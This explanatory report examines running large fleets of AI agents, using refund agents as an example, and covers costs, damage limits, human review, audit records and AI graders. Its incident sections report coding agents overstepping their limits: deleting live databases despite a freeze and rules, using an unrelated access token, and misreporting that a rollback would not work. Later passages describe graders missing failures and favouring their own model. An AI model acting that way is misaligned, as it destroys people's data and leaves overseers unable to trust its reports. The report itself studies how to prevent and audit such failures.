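Such a plan needs enough staff. If the refund fleet hit a daily cap halfway through its work, the company would save about $48,000 in tokens and have 250,000 undecided cases. Having people decide them at $12 each would cost $3 million. For routine refunds, it would usually be cheaper to let the agents continue while the company investigates the overspending.

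Caps on individual runs make more sense, because they stop a stuck agent without affecting other customers. But a cap that is too low wastes the money already spent on the runs it cuts off. Smékal first limited each run to 60 turns, which cut off 112 runs; 108 of them finished with a limit of 120. The lower limit disproportionately affected tasks with sparse descriptions, because those took more turns. A similar limit on refund agents could cut off more of the customers who struggle to explain their problem, so the company should pass the cases that are cut off to staff and check which customers are affected.

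### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

The price of AI is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on one test of advanced science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

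The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year after two years. Other estimates differ, partly because they use different tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year.

Yet many companies are spending more. Rogelberg cites research by the consultancy Bain that found token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450%. These figures imply that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

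The two measures of price also differ because Epoch AI, where Roodman and Bye published their work, tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance, while companies often move to better and more expensive models. A shop whose returns policy stays the same could keep the performance it needs and take the saving. If prices fell 13-fold a year, its token bill would drop from $97,000 a day to about $7,500 after one year. If they fell 4.7-fold, it would drop to about $21,000. To get this saving, the shop would have to keep switching to cheaper models and test each one for reliability before using it.

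A company that pays per resolution may not get any of the saving. Intercom launched Fin in 2023 at 99 cents per resolution and still charges that price.

Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the cost of human handling. With 20% of cases escalated at $12 each, the example fleet costs about $1.3 million a day in tokens and staff, and a 13-fold fall in token prices would lower that by only 7%. If the cheaper model escalated 21.5% of cases instead of 20%, the extra staff costs would cancel the saving.

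## Can the damage from a wrong action be limited?

Companies can limit much of the damage by controlling what their agents can do, mostly with methods older than language models. People can also approve the most dangerous actions, but they can check only a small share of a large fleet's work, and they miss some of the errors in what they check.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

The expected loss from a type of error is its probability multiplied by its severity, measured here in money. A fleet making 500,000 decisions a day makes 182.5 million a year. Suppose one refund in 1,000 is wrong, at an average cost of $20. Suppose also that each decision has a one in 100 million chance of leading an agent to delete the company's order database, at a cost of $10 million.

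| Error | Chance per decision | Cost each time | Expected number a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 1 in 1,000 | $20 | 182,500 | $3.65 million |
| Deleted database | 1 in 100 million | $10 million | 1.8 | $18.25 million |

The deletion is 100,000 times rarer than a wrong refund, but its expected loss is five times as large, and a single deletion might put a small company out of business.

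Testing can't rule out an error this rare, because doing so would take about 300 million decisions without a deletion, which is more than a year and a half of the fleet's work. It is much easier to make the deletion impossible or reversible.

### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent had direct access to the live database because Replit then used a single database for both testing and real data. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's account, repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

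The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack (2025) reports that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. However, SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation.

Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and restricting the agent to test databases by default. It also gave the agent the documentation, improved the restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

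In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database in nine seconds. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login details. The agent found an access token (a password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. The agent's written rules banned similar irreversible commands unless the user asked for them.

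The backups seemed to have gone too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's website had always given people 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API deleted the data at once. The 48-hour delay now applies to both, according to Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

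Amazon had a smaller incident in December 2025, though it denies that AI was to blame. Engineers let Kiro, its coding agent, change a service that shows cloud customers their costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and part of mainland China lost the service for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Kiro had the engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve the change. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, but the permissions were too broad whether or not the agent was at fault. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

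In all three cases an instruction or default setting should have held the agent back. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, Cursor had its rules, and Kiro normally asks for authorisation. The agents could act anyway because nothing outside the model stopped them. These incidents don't show how often coding agents delete things, since nobody has counted the runs in which they didn't. Refund agents also usually have less access than coding agents.

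### Limits that don't depend on the model

The shop's refund agent has few tools, and its credentials should be equally limited, so that they can't be used to delete records. The shop should also keep other credentials out of any file the agent can read. Railway already offered tokens restricted to a single project, and such a token might have saved PocketOS's database if the test environment had been a separate project.

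Spending caps need to cover the whole fleet as well as each payment. With a limit of $50 per refund, a faulty update that made every agent pay the maximum on every request would still cost $25 million a day. If the fleet normally pays about $330,000 an hour, an hourly cap of $500,000 would stop the faulty payments after about 29 minutes. The payment system has to enforce this cap, because no single agent has a record of what the other 9,999 have paid.

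Staging a change means checking it before it takes full effect. Railway can collect changes to a customer's systems and show exactly what will be different before the customer applies them. The shop could also give a new refund policy to 100 of its 10,000 agents first. If the policy made every decision wrong, the shop would have 5,000 errors in a day instead of 500,000.

Adding a delay can make many actions reversible. The shop could mark a record as deleted and erase it two days later, or wait an hour before sending a refund. It can also save regular copies of its data. Replit, for example, saves checkpoints that include the database, and users can restore them with one click. But if the shop restored a midnight copy at noon, it would lose the morning's 250,000 decisions unless it had recorded them elsewhere.

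Restoring data also doesn't undo what happened in the meantime, such as the trouble at the car-rental counters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "external impact" and recommends measuring it separately from whether the system recovered.

Backups should be in a different place from the original and need different credentials, so that one command can't delete both. Staff should also practise restoring them. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the edited footage of a reality series, and had to edit the series again and postpone it until 2027. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) attributes the loss to human error and a failed backup. TV4 denied rumours blaming an AI agent, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026).

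Some actions will still be impossible to undo, and a person should approve those. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the agent must pause, give the person structured information and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. Software has to enforce the pause, as it does with the locked transfer tool in Salesforce's bank example. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

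### How many companies want human approval

Two VentureBeat surveys in 2026 seem to show companies returning to human approval. Plumb reports that in July, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents either let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone or were building towards this within a year. By August the figure had fallen to 56%, and the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

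About 118 of August's 140 respondents worked at organisations that use such agents. If July's group was about as large, a fall of 19 percentage points is more than chance would usually produce in random samples. But the two groups were separate and self-selected. August's group included more people with the final say on buying AI (53%, compared with 44% in July), although the share also fell among them, from 88% to 61%.

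Reported use of OpenAI's testing tools also rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. A rise that large in one month suggests that the two groups of respondents already differed, so the surveys are weak evidence that companies changed their minds. They are better evidence that companies disagree, since in August 27% of all respondents already allowed some unreviewed changes and 35% ruled them out for the foreseeable future. The question was about changes to code and systems, so the answers may not apply to refunds or loans.

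### How many reviewers a fleet needs

If the fleet escalates 1% of its 500,000 daily decisions, people have to review 5,000 cases a day. At five minutes each, that takes 417 hours, or 52 people reviewing for eight hours without a break. If each person can review for six hours a day and works five days a week, the company needs about 97 employees. Escalating 20% of decisions would require 1,042 people reviewing for eight hours a day.

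The number also depends on how well the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. In this fleet, that difference would add 48,000 reviews a day and require another 500 full-time reviewers.

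### What reviewers miss

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, employees of a large technology company supervised an agent on three web tasks at once. They could edit its plan, inspect its steps and take over the browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes.

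In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the basket, but the basket contained only two. The participant believed the log. A refund reviewer who reads only the agent's summary could make the same mistake, so the review screen should also show the original order and the customer's message.

The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's method looked reasonable. The studies had too few participants to give a reliable error rate, but they suggest that a better display may speed up approvals without making them more accurate.

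*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with people at West Point, the US military academy. Participants identified something, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group switched to follow wrong advice 9.0% of the time, and the other did so 3.9% of the time. The experiment didn't measure how often people miss a problem that the AI doesn't mention.

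Neither experiment tested anything like the workload in a fleet, where a reviewer spending five minutes on each case would see 96 cases in an eight-hour day. Reviewers could well perform worse under that load. According to the Singapore Consensus, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both warned the US government about approval fatigue, in which reviewers slide into approving by reflex. Hsu and colleagues want banks to watch for the same problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that it can go on unnoticed long before anything visibly fails. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a simulation that assumes reviewers tire, in which escalating every action was less safe than escalating fewer.

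If 10% of the 5,000 decisions escalated each day were wrong and human reviewers caught half of those, the reviewers would still approve 250 wrong decisions.

### Which actions deserve a reviewer

A review is worth its cost when

p × c × L > r

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, L is the loss from an error and r is the cost of the review. Suppose a five-minute review costs $3 in wages and reviewers catch half of the errors.

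| Action | Loss if wrong | Review pays if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Small refund | $20 | 30% |
| Refund at the agent's limit | $50 | 12% |
| Deleting a database | $10 million | 1 in 1.7 million |

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a similar calculation for AI reviewers that check drafts written by AI. If a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking saves time on average once the error rate exceeds 4.5%. The AI reviewer in its experiment nearly always checked everything or nothing, and switched between the two near the break-even rate.

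The formula counts only the company's money. Wrongly refusing a refund may cost the shop nothing but still hurt the customer, and the law may require a person to be involved in some decisions regardless of cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with individual approval for actions that exceed a set value or affect vulnerable people, and monitoring for the rest.

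The shop would do better to check a random sample of small refunds than to have a reviewer approve each one. Its reviewers would then have more time for actions that nobody can undo. If there are five of those a day, one person could spend an hour on each.

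## What records make an agent's actions auditable?

Limits and reviewers reduce the harm from wrong decisions, but some customers will still complain, and the company then has to work out what its agents did. It can do this if it has recorded what each agent read and did, which instructions and model the agent used, and who authorised it. Existing tools can capture most of this, though many leave out important parts by default. Even a complete record can't establish why a language model chose one action over another.

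### One refused claim

Suppose a customer wants a $48 refund for a kettle that arrived 21 days ago. A triage agent looks up the order, misreads the date and tells the refund agent that the kettle arrived 41 days ago. The refund agent applies the shop's 30-day limit and refuses. When the customer complains, an auditor opens the shop's application log and finds one line for the case, with the time, the name of the refund service, the claim number and the word "refused".

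| The auditor's question | What the log line offers | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent decided? | A service name that 10,000 agents share | The agent's own ID and version |
| On whose authority? | Nothing | Who gave the agent the task, its limits and any approvals |
| Under which policy and model? | Nothing | The versions of the policy, prompt and model |
| With what information? | Nothing | Each tool call, with its inputs and results |
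| After which messages? | Nothing | The messages between agents, with sender and recipient |
| What led to the refusal? | Nothing | Links from each step to the earlier steps it used |

The agent's version would show whether a rise in refusals began with an update. The policy version would show which limit applied, since the shop may have shortened it from 60 days to 30 last week. The shop can store each version of a policy or prompt once and put only the version number in the trace.

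The record of each tool call should include its result as well as the tool's name. An auditor could find the mistake by comparing the delivery date from the order lookup with the triage agent's message, but not if the record showed only that the lookup succeeded. The record should also include failed attempts. If the refund agent had first tried to pay and a spending cap had blocked it, the refusal would have a different explanation.

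Linking an action to its cause is the hardest part. A trace can show that the wrong date was in the refund agent's input when it refused the refund. That makes the date a likely cause but doesn't prove it, because a language model can respond to anything in its input.

### Why accountability needs auditability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al., April 2026) argues that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable. This is close to true by definition, since the paper defines accountability as being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible. Its list of what an auditor needs is more useful: the actions, their context, enough information to check the policy, the chain of responsibility, and protection against changes to the record. Any one of these can be missing even when the other four are present.

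Suppose the shop requires a person to approve every refusal of a claim above $40. An auditor checking this rule can find that the shop complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record doesn't show which. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether any of these refusals were approved, whatever else the log contains. An empty approval field could mean that nobody approved the refusal or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each stage to tell these two cases apart, but they treat the distinction as an unsolved measurement problem.

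Nian and colleagues argue that audits would remain important even with better models or stronger blocks on forbidden actions, because failures also come from changing tools, outside services and human approvals, and a blocked action still needs an explanation. This seems right, since the auditor in the kettle case would have the same one-line log however good the model was. But auditability doesn't produce accountability unless someone acts on the evidence. The Australian government could trace every Robodebt demand to one calculation, yet it continued the scheme for years.

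### What tracing standards record

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for the data that engineers use to monitor software. Its traces consist of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a model call or an order lookup, and links to the operation that started it. In the kettle case, the trace could have one span for the triage agent, with its order lookup underneath, and another for the refund agent.

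OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's ID, name and version, the conversation, the data source, the temperature and the number of tokens. It has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that generated the response, which helps auditors detect when a provider substitutes another version.

Recording the instructions and messages is optional, and the conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* likewise lists tool calls and their results as content that is recorded only when someone opts in. A shop that keeps the default settings could therefore see that its refund agent read 6,000 tokens but not that they included the wrong date.

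A larger gap is the lack of information about authority. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the conventions identify which software ran, but not who authorised it, what limits applied, or whether it stayed within them. They are more useful to a developer looking for a bug than to an auditor. The shop can add its own fields for approvals and policy versions, but another company's tools may not recognise them.

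Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods usually capture individual model and tool calls well, but capture permissions, reasoning and interactions between agents less consistently. Missing records of interactions are a problem for fleets, where an error such as a wrong delivery date can arise when one agent hands work to another.

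Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, noted in October that the conventions were still not stable and that different tools may use different names for the same field. A search for all refusals by one agent version could therefore miss some without warning. Suppliers are adopting the format anyway. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic began a public test in October of a feature that exports traces from Claude agents in OpenTelemetry's format.

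### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A record is weak evidence if the company can quietly edit it after a complaint. Hash chains make edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and almost any change to the text produces a different one. In a hash chain, software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic can illustrate the idea. Starting from zero, we calculate each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the number in the entry and keeping the last two digits. An employee might then try to hide the triage agent's mistake by changing the lookup result from 21 days to 41.

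| Entry | Original fingerprint | Correct fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer claims $48 | 48 | 48 |
| Lookup returns 21 days (changed to 41) | 57 | 77 |
| Agent refuses under the 30-day limit | 29 | 69 |

If the employee changes only the lookup result, the auditor recalculates the second fingerprint, gets 77 and sees that the log has 57. If the employee also replaces 57 with 77, the third fingerprint should be 69, but the log has 29. To hide the change, the employee would have to recalculate every later fingerprint in the log.

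Someone with full control of the log could rewrite the chain. To guard against this, the shop can regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor. If the auditor holds the original fingerprint, 29, it can detect a rewritten chain that ends in 69. The shop can also sign entries digitally so that outsiders can check who signed them without relying on the shop's own system. But whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false entry.

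A chain can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the lookup tool had returned the wrong date, or the software had recorded it wrongly, every fingerprint would still match. The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged, or show that someone removed the newest entries before an outsider received a fingerprint covering them.

The log of the failed pizza order listed an item that wasn't in the basket. To catch such errors, the auditor needs a second source, such as the bank's list of payments. Wang and colleagues distinguish logging inside the agent's software from logging at an outside point, such as a gateway that every tool call passes through. An outside log can record actions that the agent's software misses, but it usually contains less about what the agent was doing. Few of the methods they reviewed combine the two.

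### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an agent system should answer six standard questions about its records. They call this an Auditability Card and fill one in for Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs.

| Question | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which actions does it record? | Tool calls, with inputs, outputs, time and policy decision |
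| Which stages of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, waiting and approved calls, but not chains of delegation |
| Which policies can software check? | Structural rules, such as requiring approval before a certain tool runs |
| Whom can it identify as responsible? | The agent that made the call, but only part of the chain above it |
| What protects the record? | A hash chain and digital signatures |
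| What happens if logs are missing? | It has no way to recover them |

With a card like this, the shop would know before buying Aegis that the program might not trace the kettle error to the triage agent.

Aegis also shows that good records need not slow agents down. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. In tests it blocked all 48 attacks but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a fleet that makes 500,000 decisions a day, with one tool call per decision, would have 6,000 legitimate calls a day blocked or waiting for a person to review them. A company that wants only the records could let every call through and log it.

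The evidence that public agent software lacks good records is less direct. A scan of six well-known open-source projects found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept a model's output without checking it. Such weaknesses can make records untrustworthy, but the scan didn't measure how much of an agent's work an auditor could reconstruct.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built all the tools behind these results and haven't yet shown a complete audit of a deployed system. They also list six open problems. Before deployment, developers need a way to predict from the code which records will be missing, and a minimum record of origin for any add-on that an agent selects while working. During a run, software needs to follow delegation between agents built on different frameworks and check rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on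 disclosing anything that could identify a customer. After a failure, investigators need methods that work despite sabotage, and ways to combine partial records held by several companies.

The rules that depend on meaning are especially important for refunds. Software can check that the agent looked up the order before refusing a refund, but it can't easily check whether the agent treated a customer's hardship fairly.

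### Why running the agent again isn't enough

An auditor can't reliably reconstruct the refusal by giving the agent the same case again, because the original decision came partly from random sampling, and the order record, policy or model may have changed since. Setting a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, only makes the same result "more likely", according to OpenTelemetry's conventions. Numerical differences between busy and quiet servers can also change the output, even at temperature zero.

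Suppose the refund agent refuses a certain claim 30% of the time. If it refused the real customer and the auditor reruns it once, there is a 70% chance that it will approve the claim. The auditor could easily conclude that someone had falsified the record, even though the agent's decision can differ from run to run.

Replay is still useful if the shop has saved the model's outputs and the tool results. The auditor can feed these through the surrounding software and check that it handled them correctly, for example that it enforced the spending cap. The auditor can also run the model many times on the saved input. If the model refuses in 97 of 100 runs, something in the input or instructions probably favours refusal, whereas if it refuses in only three, the original refusal was probably due to chance. Rerunning the model does not recover what happened inside it during the original run.

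### Why an agent's explanation may be wrong

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the business can save this text. The text is valuable evidence of what the model produced before making a decision, but it may omit factors that determined it.

In the experiment with similar past cases, relabelling those cases alone reversed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's decision on an Airbnb guest's refund. An explanation that mentioned only the guest's hot water would have omitted what changed the result. The experiment on neighbourhoods gives more direct evidence, because it examined the reasons the model gave. When Mistral-7B denied applications from minority areas, it tended to list extra reasons. These can't have come from the applicants' finances, which were the same in both versions. Mistral-7B is a small model, and larger ones may do better.

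Some tools try to reconstruct reasoning that the agent never wrote down. Wang and colleagues describe one, Watson, that infers it from the agent's inputs and outputs. They note that the result is further removed from anything an observer recorded. An auditor should treat such a reconstruction as a hypothesis and label it as one, so that nobody mistakes it for the agent's own output.

A better check is to change one thing in the saved input and run the agent many times. If correcting the delivery date to 21 days cuts refusals from 97 in 100 to 2 in 100, the date affects the decision, whatever explanation the agent gave. Doing this for every suspicious case in a large fleet calls for automated fault-finding.

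### When only the final text survives

Sometimes the trace is gone. An employee might paste a credit memo into an email, leaving the recipient unable to tell which of several agents wrote the paragraph with the error. In March 2026, some of the same researchers proposed a method for such cases called implicit execution tracing, which hides a faint statistical signature in the text as each agent writes it (Nian, Cao and colleagues, *When Only the Final Text Survives*, 2026).

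Each agent has a secret key. Before the software draws the next token, it slightly raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding text. A reader won't notice, but over many tokens the agent's choices match its own key better than any other. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window of 64 tokens along the text and calculates how well each key fits the tokens inside it. One agent's contribution probably ends and another's begins where the best-fitting key changes.

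In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, given only the text, assigned at most 32% correctly. But a statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent, without using signatures, reached 73% to 77%. Two older signature methods, adapted for the purpose, reached 74% to 84%, so the new method's lead over the best alternatives is fairly small. The signatures caused no significant loss of accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics, but with only 100 problems of each kind, the tests could have missed a small loss.

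The researchers also tested whether the signature helps identify which agent caused a failure. Three existing methods found the right agent 35% to 54% of the time when the transcript included agents' names, but at most 4.2% of the time when it didn't. Signatures raised this lower rate to between 21.5% and 24.5%, so an auditor who relied on them would still blame the wrong agent, or none, in at least three cases out of four.

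The signature survives some editing. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders made little difference, and translating the text into French and back lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by over five points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unsigned text. The tests didn't include deliberate attempts to remove or forge a signature.

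The method also works only if every agent cooperates from the start and the company can adjust token scores. A company that rents its model usually can't do this without the provider's help. The method recovers which agents wrote the text, but not the tool results or messages that led to it. It suits jointly written documents much better than refunds, because a payment leaves no text to examine. Even for documents, a normal trace is far more informative.

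### The cost of keeping everything

Storage is the smallest problem. If the shop saves the full input to every model call, the eight-turn refund run described earlier takes up 47,600 tokens. At about four bytes per token, the fleet would produce 95 gigabytes a day, or 35 terabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year's traces would cost about $700 a month, compared with a token bill of $97,000 a day. Saving repeated text and shared instructions only once would cut the volume by about 90%.

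OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that adding tracing to each new agent framework takes engineers substantial work, because they have to map its operations to the standard, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. The project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work while engineers review the agents' plans and code.

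Full records are hard to reconcile with privacy. A customer who asks for a late refund may mention a hospital stay, and a complete trace repeats that message in its record of every later model call. Data-protection rules such as the EU's GDPR require companies to keep no more personal data than they need, but an auditor may need the sentence about the hospital stay even if the shop would rather delete it.

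The shop can keep the messages encrypted in a separate store and put only their fingerprints in the hash chain. It can then delete a message without breaking the chain, though nobody can audit that message any more. Nian and colleagues mention similar techniques but haven't established which of them preserve enough detail for an audit. The law also affects how long the shop must keep its records.

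Traces contain trade secrets too. The refund agent's prompt might reveal which claims trigger a fraud check, which could help a fraudster avoid one. The shop therefore has good reason not to send a complete trace to every customer who complains. It could instead give the customer the facts and the policy behind the decision, and let an independent auditor read the rest in confidence.

### What makers of agents disclose

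A company that buys an agent depends on the agent's maker for much of this evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Ten provided detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when users reached a limit. For many of the business products, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

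Outsiders often can't identify an agent either. Only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifiers that let websites recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that the receiving site could verify where they came from. A shop may therefore be unable to record which agent submitted a refund claim for a customer.

The researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety and testing. Business products had the highest share of entries without public information, at 66%. These figures cover only what makers publish, and some may give paying customers more information. When the researchers asked for corrections to the entries, only four of the 30 makers gave substantive comments. Some products have also changed since then. Anthropic, for example, has added a trace export.

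Responsibility for the records is often split as well. When a business builds an agent on another company's platform, the platform's maker can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. If the kettle refusal came from an agent built this way, the shop might hold the policy and the order record while the platform held the messages between agents. The shop should settle in the contract who keeps each record, for how long, and who may read it after a complaint.

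## Can auditors find the faults in a large fleet?

Auditors can find many of the faults that recur in a fleet, but they will miss most individual wrong decisions. They have to notice that a decision was wrong, and then find which agent caused the error and at which step. Good records make both possible, but people can read only a tiny share of 500,000 decisions a day, and AI tools that read the rest make many mistakes.

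### How many decisions people must check

Suppose a fault causes one bad decision in 1,000. As in the trial of the new refund agent, about 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, since the chance of seeing none is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The number of checks needed is the same for a fleet of any size, provided the sample is a small part of its work. On average the sample would contain three bad decisions, which is enough to reveal the fault but not to measure its rate precisely.

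At five minutes each, 3,000 checks take 250 hours. One reviewer could do about 100 a day and finish in a month, but would have only a 10% chance of seeing the fault on any given day. The fault would take about ten days to turn up, and by then the fleet would have made 5,000 wrong decisions. If reviewers notice only half of the errors they look at, they would need 6,000 checks.

Auditors can check far fewer cases if they know where to look. Suppose the fault affects only refunds to gift cards, which make up 2% of cases, and spoils 5% of those. It still spoils one decision in 1,000 overall, but auditors need to check only about 60 gift-card cases for the same 95% chance of seeing it. The shop should therefore take separate samples for each payment method, type of request and group of customers, and take extra ones after every update.

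Complaints can't replace sampling. Customers who receive money by mistake rarely complain, and some whose valid claims the shop refuses simply give up.

### What an AI grader adds

An AI grader, a language model that judges whether another agent's run was correct, can read every decision. Suppose the fleet makes 500,000 decisions a day, 500 of them wrong, and the grader catches half of the errors but wrongly flags 1% of the good decisions. It flags 250 errors and 4,995 good decisions, so fewer than 5% of the decisions it flags are errors.

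| Errors a day | Share of errors caught | Good decisions wrongly flagged | Flags a day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 1% | 5,245 | 4.8% |
| 500 | 90% | 1% | 5,445 | 8.3% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.1% | 750 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 1% | 7,450 | 34% |

Even the first grader is useful, because the 5,245 decisions it flags include 250 errors, while a random sample of the same size would include about five. When errors are rare, cutting false flags saves reviewers far more work than catching more errors does.

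Current models may do worse than this if they have to work out for themselves what counts as an error. Barres and colleagues had five models read 446 of the simulated workdays from CoworkerBench, each three times. The models saw everything the agent could see at the start of the day and every action it took, but not the benchmark's list of checks. Their only task was to judge whether the agent had handled the workday well.

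| Grader | Failed runs it caught | Good runs it wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 69% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 30% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 22% | 3% |

Four of the five models missed more than half of the failed runs. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the fewest false alarms, but a grader with the same detection and false-alarm rates would flag about 15,000 good refund decisions a day and catch 110 bad ones. Refunds are probably easier to judge than whole workdays, so a grader checking refunds might do better.

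Barres and colleagues examined failures that a grader had let pass, on checks that reviewers had rated fair. In 47% of these cases the grader's explanation never mentioned the mistake, and in 39% it described the mistake and called it correct. For example, every time the graders assessed the two workdays on which GPT-6.2 Astra made its unauthorised offer to an advertiser, they passed both. Three of the five graders were also more lenient towards runs by their own model, and the share of failures they caught in those runs was 24 to 33 percentage points lower than expected. A shop should therefore not use the same model to handle refunds and to grade that work.

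Written checks help a great deal. CoworkerBench's own grader, which has such checks, agreed with two human reviewers on 94.7% of 150 runs, though the reviewers had already seen its rulings, which may have raised the agreement. In all eight disagreements, the grader passed a run that the reviewers failed. The shop could ask whether the customer mentioned a hardship that the policy covers and whether the agent took it into account, instead of asking whether the agent handled the refund well.

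The checks should cover what the agent did along the way as well as the final result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room. The build then worked, so the test scored the run as solved.

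### Finding the step that went wrong

Once auditors know that a decision was wrong, they need to identify which agent caused the failure, and at which step. This is called failure attribution. Most research on it builds on Who&When, a dataset introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the kettle case, the decisive error is the triage agent's misreading of the delivery date, not the refund agent's refusal.

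The dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts divided the runs among themselves and recorded which agent caused each failure, at which step, and why. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. Each then checked another's work. The whole process took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run.

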